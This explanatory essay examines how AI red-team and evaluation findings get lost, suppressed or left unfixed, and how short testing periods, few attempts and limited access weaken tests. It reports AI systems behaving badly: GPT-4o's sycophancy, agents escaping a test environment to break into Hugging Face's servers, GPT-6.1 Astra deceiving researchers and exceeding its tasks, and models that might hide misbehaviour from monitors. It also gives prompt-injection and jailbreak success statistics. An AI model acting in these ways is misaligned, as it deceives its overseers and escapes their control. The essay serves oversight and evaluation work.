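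Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the pre-release tests did not measure it. Managers considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to release it, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

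By OpenAI's account, the problem was missed mainly because nobody looked for it properly. The testers were uneasy, but they had not documented a failure that anyone else could check, so their unease did not amount to a finding. In this account, the decision-makers considered the testers' unease and gave it too little weight, but did not suppress it. However, OpenAI is the only source for these events, and its review does not include the testers' original comments, so outsiders can't tell whether a sharper warning was softened to "slightly off" before it reached the decision-makers.

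Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Willison (2025) has a good point, particularly about the A/B test, because people tend to enjoy flattery. A sycophantic model would be expected to do well in a test of whether users like it, so the favourable result was no evidence against the testers' worry. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse, so user approval may have contributed to the fault as well as to the decision to release the model.

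The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and a company that stopped every launch on a hunch would release very little. OpenAI has not said how often such hunches turn out to be right. But without cancelling the launch, the company could have given the uneasy testers a few more days to look for examples, and dropped the concern if they found none.

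### The unpublished government report

In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, organised an exercise in which some 40 people attacked AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Wired reported in August 2025 that the resulting report had never been published. According to The Decoder's summary of Wired's story, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model would explain how to join terrorist groups if a user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also tried out NIST's own list of AI risks and reportedly found some categories too vague to use.

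A participant confirmed in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written a report that nobody had published. The participant hinted at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, when President Trump took office. Several anonymous sources told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

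Some details fit a political explanation less well. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. Officials also plainly did not try to erase all trace of the programme. NIST has published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on a closely related exercise from the same programme. It covers seven applications from five organisations. In October 2025 the organisers described the design of the Arlington exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, though they referred to NIST only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

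Whether this was suppression depends partly on who did not get the findings. The four companies whose products were attacked had applied to take part, and company representatives were in the room, so they probably learned about their own weaknesses. But anyone can download Llama and build on it, and a firm running a Llama chatbot for Gujarati speakers could have tested for the problem if it had known. If the anonymous sources are right, officials deliberately kept the report from such firms, which was suppression even if they only wanted to stay out of trouble. It was not suppression if the report simply stalled during a change of government.

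### OpenAI's disputes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

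This warning was about how OpenAI supervised its tests. It was not a red-team finding, because the employees were not reporting a failure that a test had produced. A warning can still get lost at the same points as a finding. This one reached executives, so if it was lost, that happened when they decided what to do about it. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, which is better evidence than somebody's recollection. The claim that the company added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, whom the article does not name. According to an AI-generated summary published with one reprint, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported issues.

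If the emails had identified a gap in monitoring that the agents later got through, it would be fair to conclude that the executives could have prevented the break-in by listening. A general complaint about too little monitoring would show poor judgement by the executives, but not that acting on it would have stopped the agents.

In the same article, which Business Standard (2026) also carried, independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other weaknesses that would have exposed ChatGPT users' conversations. They said the company at first disregarded these findings.

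Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three called the company's reasons pretexts and said it was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the incident. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated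 reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied the allegations. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter, including continued work with outside researchers.

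The dismissals did not suppress the findings about Hugging Face, because METR had published its report about a month earlier, in late August. The researchers were worried about the future, and wrote that the dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. An employee who fears the same treatment may give the next evaluator less information, or not look for the problem at all. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it.

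The dispute would be easier to settle with the investigation's written conclusions and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish either. Until someone does, the public has little evidence against which to check the two conflicting accounts.

### Secrecy, doubtful findings and known flaws

An organisation can have good reasons to withhold a finding. If the furniture shop published the wrong-address trick before repairing its chatbot, stalkers could use it. The shop can keep the exact wording from the public while giving it to its engineers, its managers and any other firm running the same chatbot. It can also promise to publish once the repair is in place. Withholding becomes suppression when the people responsible for the repair don't get the details either, which makes the flaw less likely to be fixed.

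Outsiders find it hard to check whether secrecy protects security or hides bad findings. After the FAA inquiry, the government withheld much of the new agency's letter about its covert tests as "Sensitive Security Information". That is understandable, because knowing how testers choose airports could help a terrorist. Dzakovic complained that officials were also keeping the inspector general's report secret, although it contained no classified information. He argued that the looser label they used lacked the usual checks. One safeguard is an independent reader who sees the full version, as the Special Counsel did.

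Flaws in Llama are harder to disclose safely, because nobody has a list of everyone who runs it. A warning that reaches every firm that could act will also reach attackers. But a tester can say that the safeguards fail in Telugu without publishing the prompts that get past them.

Engineers may also reject a finding because they can't reproduce it. Often they are right to, since the tester may have misread a reply or used an old version. But chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, there is about an 82 per cent chance that 20 attempts to repeat it will all fail. To reject a finding honestly, engineers therefore need to record how many attempts they made and on which version, keep the original conversation on file as unconfirmed, and let the tester reply. If they try three times and delete the entry, whoever sees a similar failure later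 will think it is the first. If they stopped at three because they wanted the entry gone, they have suppressed the finding.

The last hard case is a release with a known flaw. After its repair, the shop's chatbot still told strangers which collection point was nearest to a customer. The managers might decide to launch anyway because the fix would take a month and they judge the risk to be small. This is not suppression within the company if someone with the authority to stop the launch read the unsoftened finding and wrote down the reasons for going ahead. The reasons may still be bad, but other people can then examine them, and the managers can't later claim that nobody told them. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update explained such a choice afterwards. A record written before the release would be better evidence, because its writers wouldn't have known the outcome.

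A recorded decision shows only that the people who took part in it were open with one another. Customers could act on the collection-point flaw too, by choosing a collection point further from home or ordering elsewhere. If the shop assures them that its chatbot reveals nothing about where they live, its managers have still suppressed the finding.

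## Whether reported findings lead to changes

A finding can reach the right person in plain words and still change nothing. Suppose a university group emails the furniture shop to say that its chatbot gives a delivery driver's mobile number to anyone who claims to be waiting at the door. The managing director reads the email, thanks the group and files it. Strangers can still get the driver's number, even though nobody has suppressed the finding.

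An adequate response to a finding has four parts. The shop acknowledges the finding, so that the group knows who is dealing with it. Someone judges how serious it is and gives reasons. The shop then fixes the chatbot, or someone with the authority to order a fix records a decision to accept the risk. After a fix, testers check that it worked.

The shop doesn't have to agree with the group. It might reply that the number reaches a switchboard, which hides the driver's own number, so the danger is small. If that is true and somebody writes it down, the shop has responded adequately without changing the chatbot. An accepted risk leaves no repair to retest, but the decision goes out of date when the reasons for it no longer hold, for example if the shop stops using the switchboard.

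A retest needs an earlier result to compare with. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that AI companies must test both before and after they add safety measures. Suppose the driver's number comes out in 2 of 500 attempts after the repair. If it came out in 40 of 500 before, the repair made a large difference, but if it came out in 3, the difference could easily be chance. A shop that published only the result from after the repair would look equally safe in both cases.

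Fixing one fault can also introduce another. The chatbot might stop reading out the driver's number but start offering to connect the call instead. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies report their actions and justify them to an outside body that checks AI systems. That body would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and look for related faults introduced by the correction. Developers accept at least part of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists confirming claims about safety measures among the uses of outside assessments, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar purpose.

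If the shop only files the report, its customers and drivers face the same risk as if the testers had found nothing, and the exercise may be as superficial as the rail operator's. Unlike a clean report, though, a filed one records problems that a new manager, an investigator or a court can look up later, as investigators did with the FAA red team's records after September 2001.

### What happened to 1,120 published findings

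In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often AI companies act on the findings of third-party evaluators, meaning testers from outside the developer. Their study from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

The researchers started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classed 211 (19 per cent) as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks, which set out the dangers these companies take seriously and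 what they will do about them. The other 909 findings could include worrying results that did not meet all three criteria, such as those about an unnamed model.

Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each one. The response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. They found no such response to 154 of these findings (86 per cent).

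An invented example shows which findings these definitions cover. A government institute tests a new model and reports that it does well in chemistry exams, that it refuses some harmless medical questions, and that testers got it to give working instructions for breaking into a company's network. The exam result is not adverse. The refusals are a nuisance but unlikely to be a hazard under a developer's safety framework. The break-in instructions would probably count as adverse and, if they were good enough to help a real attacker, as a significant risk. The developer could then respond in several ways.

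| What the developer does | Does it meet the study's definition of a response? | Could it be an adequate response? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says in public that it takes security seriously | No | No |
| Adds a suitable safeguard, announces it and credits the institute | Yes | Yes, once a retest shows that it works |
| Adds and announces the same safeguard without mentioning the institute | No | Yes, once a retest shows that it works |
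| Adds the same safeguard and tells nobody outside | No | Yes, but outsiders cannot check |
| Publishes its reasons for accepting the risk | No, because it has mitigated nothing | Yes, if the reasons are sound |

The study's definition of a response therefore requires more publicity and credit than an adequate response needs, but it doesn't require the fix to work. The safeguard may have failed for some of the 25 findings counted as getting a response, and companies may have handled some of the other 154 well.

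Casper and colleagues documented some use by policymakers of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The low figure is partly to be expected, because legislators tend to respond to a body of evidence and seldom name the one test that persuaded them. Even so, almost nothing obliged a company to act on these findings. The researchers compared this with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies more consistent. The FAA's record shows the risk of relying on formal powers alone, since the agency could fine airlines but did not track their repairs.

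### From no public response to no response

A reader could easily shorten the result to "AI companies ignore 86 per cent of safety findings". The percentage applies to the 179 most serious findings, and the 154 without a response make up 14 per cent of all 1,120. The word "ignore" is a bigger problem. To get from a missing public response to a missing response, five things must be true of each finding:

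1. The developer knew about it.
2. It was correct, and serious enough to need a mitigation.
3. A developer that had made the mitigation would have announced it.
4. The announcement would have credited the outside evaluators.
5. The researchers would have found the announcement.

Developers probably knew about most of the findings, since all of them had appeared in published reports, but publication does not guarantee this. Longpre and Appel (2025) warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell one developer but not others with the same problem. An academic paper on a trick that works against six companies' models may have reached the safety staff of only one. The other five would then be at fault for not keeping up with research on their own products, which is different from reading a warning and doing nothing.

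Disputes about severity have a limited effect on the result. A developer may believe, perhaps correctly, that a model's break-in instructions contain nothing a search engine wouldn't find. The researchers reduced this problem by taking their definition of a hazard from developers' own frameworks, although they still had to judge whether each finding fitted. Suppose they misjudged a third of the 154 findings that received no response, and those 51 needed no mitigation. Removing them leaves 103 of 128 findings without a response, or 80 per cent. If they misjudged half, the figure is 75 per cent.

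Private fixes could change the picture much more. A developer may patch a safeguard within a day and see no reason to announce it, or replace the model a few months later with one that no longer has the flaw. It may also stay quiet because announcing a repair means admitting there was a flaw. Outsiders can infer little from such silence, as China's AI industry shows. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, but noted that the companies could have tested in private.

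Security is a weaker excuse for silence here than for an unpublished flaw, because the evaluators had already made these findings public. A company might reasonably keep quiet about how a new safeguard works, since attackers would use the details to get round it. But it could still say that it had tightened its protection against the attack a named institute reported, and give the institute the details in confidence. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the company and an oversight body get the full record and other parties get only what concerns them.

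Requiring companies to credit the outside evaluators probably excludes some real responses. A company's own red team may have already found the same flaw, in which case crediting the outsiders would be wrong. Or the engineers may have received several reports of similar attacks and built one safeguard against all of them, which the company then described in general terms. The requirement makes sense for Casper and colleagues, who wanted to know whether outside evaluations make a difference, because a fix that would have happened anyway is no evidence that they do. But it makes their figure a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

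Finally, the researchers may have missed some announcements, which can be hard to find. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, researchers used web searches, manual checks of company sites and an AI search agent, and invited the 178 companies for which they had contact details to correct the record. They still thought they might have missed some documents and had probably underestimated what companies do. Companies may also have had too little time to make changes. A finding published at the end of August 2026 was less than twelve weeks old when the Belfer Center study appeared, and some repairs to a large model take longer than that.

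### What the 86 per cent still supports

Any estimate of how many findings led to a fix depends mostly on what share of their fixes developers announce and credit, which nobody outside the companies knows. The study found 25 fixes that developers had announced and credited. If those were half of all fixes, there were about 50, covering 28 per cent of the 179 serious findings. If they were one in four, there were about 100, covering 56 per cent. If they were one in seven, there were 175, covering nearly all the findings.

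The most generous reading is that developers solved all these serious problems but did not announce, or did not credit, about six of every seven fixes. This is possible, but companies like to advertise their safety work, so it would be odd for them to pass up so many chances. More likely, many of the 154 findings led to no change, though we can only guess how many. The findings also do not represent 154 separate decisions, because one report can contain several and one unresponsive company could account for a large share.

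The researchers' own conclusion, which is more cautious and much better supported, is that there is limited public evidence that frontier developers consistently respond to outside findings "attributably and verifiably". A hospital that builds a service on one of these models can't find out from public documents whether the developer has dealt with a published flaw. Even if the developer has fixed it privately, the hospital doesn't know, so it must test for the flaw itself or take the risk.

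Access to companies' internal records could settle much of the dispute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluator METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. Someone with that access could sample the 154 findings and check whether an engineer opened a ticket for each, what happened to the ticket and whether anyone retested. *Unmitigated?* suggests less demanding methods for its own subject, such as interviewing companies or collecting incident reports and enforcement actions.

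### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working through tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company held the model back because it had fallen short on safety.

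OpenAI found the problems in its own tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for the same basic reason, that the model did not meet safety standards. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had missed the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. These accounts don't give the scores or the pass mark. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model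 was to cause harm.

OpenAI itself decided to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026). But he said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need to be able to find out how companies make them. It would help to know, for instance, whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results, and whether Jain could have stopped the launch even if a chief executive objected.

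Even without those details, this is strong evidence that the tests were not superficial. They produced a finding, the finding reached people with the power to act, and the company gave up a planned launch. With the GPT-4o update of April 2025, managers' only warning was some testers' unease, whereas this time they had test results to compare with a standard. The company also had more reason to be careful, because it had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier. The delay may also have been easier to accept than most, because OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before.

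The case shows that an internal finding can stop a frontier release, which none of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review had done. It can't show how often this happens, because the public would have seen the same headline whether OpenAI had two equally serious internal findings in 2026 and acted on both, or had fifty and acted on one. It is also consistent with the Belfer Center's figure, which covers findings by outsiders up to August. A developer's own testers can raise a problem while the launch can still be delayed, whereas academics often get a model only at public release, when a fix means changing a product that people already use.

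Shelving a release is also an incomplete response to a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. It protects customers, but an unreleased model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The company still has to find out what caused the behaviour and decide who may use the model internally and under what supervision. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not remove the problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Rerunning the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be a start, but OpenAI would need new tests, not used in training, to show that the later model was more honest and had not just learned to pass.

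## Under-resourcing: time, people, attempts and access

OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers had found a problem. If testers lack the resources to find flaws, even managers who are willing to delay a launch have no findings to act on.

Whether a test has enough resources depends on the question it is meant to answer. The furniture shop's testers needed only an afternoon to show that the chatbot could leak an address, because one leak was enough to prove it. If the managing director asked whether strangers would get an address less than once a month, they might need several weeks, thousands of attempts and the chatbot's logs.

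An organisation can fix under-resourcing either by paying for more testing or by narrowing the question the test is meant to answer. A team with three days can honestly report that the 40 tricks that worked on last year's chatbot no longer work, but the exercise becomes superficial if the company then announces that the chatbot is safe.

### Calendar time

Money can't shorten every part of a test. Testers have to learn how a system works, write tasks, find and fix the broken ones, and check any surprising results.

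*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives rough durations for different kinds of tests. Automated tests could run within a few days, but quality checks and reporting stretched the whole process to one or two weeks. Tests with some manual work took one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming could take several weeks. The institute planned to start with the quick tests and go deeper only if they produced something worrying. This saves time but fails if the quick tests miss a problem, and the institute did not yet know how often that would happen.

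Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

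In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4, was now giving testers only days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

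OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same article includes a more specific complaint that greater efficiency does not resolve. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as whether a model given extra training could help develop biological weapons, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models.

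The contrast between six months and a few days is also imprecise. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not state how long they had access. For o3, one of the models in the 2025 dispute, the evaluator METR had about three weeks. So the report of "days" may have been accurate for some testers and wrong for others. The list may contain errors, because an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. It also omits models with no disclosed testing period.

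In 2026, the disclosed testing periods were still mostly short. According to miclchen, the UK institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February, and its American counterpart had a week. Three days is less than the UK institute once allowed for even its lightest round of testing, though the institute could presumably reuse tests from earlier Claude models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received its first version of the model 12 days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. This was a good response to under-resourcing, since a rushed clean result would have given people unjustified reassurance. In April, SecureBio had eight days to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological risks.

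Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that METR had a somewhat longer period with Mythos 5.1, 10 business days, which is half the EU's figure. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on how it was tested and what was found. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use.

The UK institute got no access before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The previous model, Mythos 5, had earlier submitted malicious code to a real software project while the institute was testing it. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment. That could explain the exclusion, but eWeek treated the reason as an open question.

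### Skilled people and what the work costs them

A long testing period achieves little if nobody on the team knows where to look. UK AISI found that expert red teaming gave deeper insight than automated tests but took so much human effort that testers usually tried each scenario only once. If a failure appears in one attempt in ten, an expert who tries once has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

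Skill is also unevenly spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails, web pages or code. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Headcount is therefore a poor way to judge a team, although numbers and rank can matter in other ways, as they did for the six junior testers in China who faced seventeen senior engineers.

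The relevant skill does not have to be technical. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked 20 people from stereotyped groups to elicit harmful behaviour from language models. The participants made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes, and the researchers judged 52 successful. This was plenty to answer the narrow question of whether a model would produce such behaviour at all.

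The task was also tiring. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales. Effort got the highest average score (8.40), followed by mental demand (7.00), and frustration averaged 5.75. One person asked to stop ten minutes early. The researchers concluded that the task was mentally demanding and emotionally taxing. But the questionnaire measures workload, and one session with 20 people can't show how reading abusive or violent replies every day for a year affects someone.

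Little public information exists about support for testers. Anthropic's system card has one paragraph on crowd workers, who work for the company through outside platforms on tasks that include adversarial testing. According to the card, Anthropic works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, commit to safe working practices and follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". The details are in procurement contracts, so a reader of the card can't tell what help a distressed tester gets, such as counselling or a change of task.

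Tester welfare also affects how much testing a team can do. Most people probably can't read disturbing material for eight hours a day and still test well, so a plan based on those hours is likely to overstate the team's capacity. Breaks, rotation and counselling take up part of the budget, but without them tired testers may skim and experienced ones may leave.

### Attempts and computing power

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot leaks an address in one attempt in 1,000. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A hundred attempts would have only a 9.5 per cent chance of finding the leak.

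If no leak appears, the shop can again be 95 per cent confident only that the leak rate is below about 3/*n*, where the 3 is roughly −ln 0.05.

| Independent attempts | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure | Highest plausible rate if none appears | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
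| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | about 0.0001% | 1 |

If one use in 1,000 went wrong, a service with a million uses a day would have about 1,000 failures a day, yet a team that made 100 attempts would probably report none. The comparison is fairest for failures that ordinary users can trigger. If a failure needs a deliberate attack, only one use in 10,000 is an attack, and one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the service would average one failure every ten days.

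Testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day in a system used a million times a day. In Ofcom's hypothetical exercise, running 10,000 prompts took 55 person-days. At that pace, three million would take one person about 75 years. Only software can make that many attempts, and the team would still need computing power and permission to send the requests. Charnock and colleagues note that the limits companies place on ordinary accounts can prevent outside testers from collecting enough results.

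Real attempts are not independent, so the table overstates how much a run of failed attempts can rule out. Suppose the shop's 1,000 attempts consist of ten tricks, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and a trick works either in every wording or in none. If every attempt fails, the shop has evidence about only ten tricks. It can then rule out a success rate above about 26 per cent for such tricks, compared with 0.3 per cent in the table. Most real tests fall between this case and full independence.

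Attackers also adapt. They drop what fails, build on what nearly worked and tell one another about successes, so a trick that took 3,000 attempts to find may work on the first attempt the next day. But attackers often know less about the target than testers do, and a service may block an account that keeps trying.

Anthropic's system card shows how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. The results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. The benchmark covers the same hidden-instruction attacks as the company's 2026 competition. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across different models and tried them in 37 scenarios.

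| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Most models from other developers on the benchmark had rates between 24 and 53 per cent within 15 attempts. All three Claude models would have looked nearly perfect to a tester who tried each scenario only once. But the rates rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. Fable 5's rate rose from 0.6 per cent on one attempt to 6.5 per cent within 15, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 8.6 per cent. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones are mostly wasted.

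The same pattern appeared more strongly in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

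A better attacker can make much more difference than more attempts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 2.68 per cent of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. With the same scenarios and number of attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93 per cent. Against Fable 5.1 it rose from 9.26 to 56.87 per cent, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Anthropic treats the new attacker as a stress test because it was trained on the same scenarios used to test it. Even so, anyone relying on the first 8,000 attempts would have badly misjudged how Opus 5 would withstand a determined opponent.

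Testers also show little sign of running out of attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts until the end of the competition. That growth should have slowed if participants had been running out of ideas that worked.

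Models seem to have improved, but it is uncertain by how much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, where success rates on a subset of the attacks approached 100 per cent within 10 queries for most models. The two competitions and the later benchmark used different attacks, scenarios and definitions of success, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that such differences often undermine conclusions about which system is safer.

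### Access to the system

Many outside testers can only type a request and read the reply. When the chatbot refuses, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained not to share it, or would have answered if a separate filter hadn't blocked the request. The difference matters because an attacker may get round a filter but can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

Testers sometimes can't be sure which model they are testing. In June 2026, independent organisations tried to evaluate the public version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters blocked some of their prompts and sent others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On one benchmark, every prompt went to the older model, so the result described that model instead.

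The same problem affected Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 95 per cent of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 369 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.8 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate across all the requests could be higher still, because the filter had let these 369 through and they may have been milder than the rest. The test still fairly reflected what customers would experience, since they would get the same substitutions, but it provided little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

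Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. A developer can make this more informative by switching off filters or providing a version without safety training. With grey-box access, testers can also see some of the model's internal values or train it further. With white-box access, they can inspect and change all of its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues treat time and the information testers receive, such as details of training data and safeguards, separately.

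Deeper access can make up for a shortage of attempts. One form of grey-box access lets testers see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. With this, the furniture shop's testers could learn, without sending the prompt thousands of times, that a forbidden reply had a probability of one in 1,000, but they would still have to work out which prompts to try.

Some failures are hard to find from outside, however many attempts testers make. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, because a deceptive model that recognised tests could look harmless in all of them. This access does not guarantee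 an answer, because methods for interpreting those internals are still imperfect.

METR (2026) made a related point in June about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shared incidents from its own use of its models, including attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. It saw no way to rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deeper access to a company's internal systems than such tests provide.

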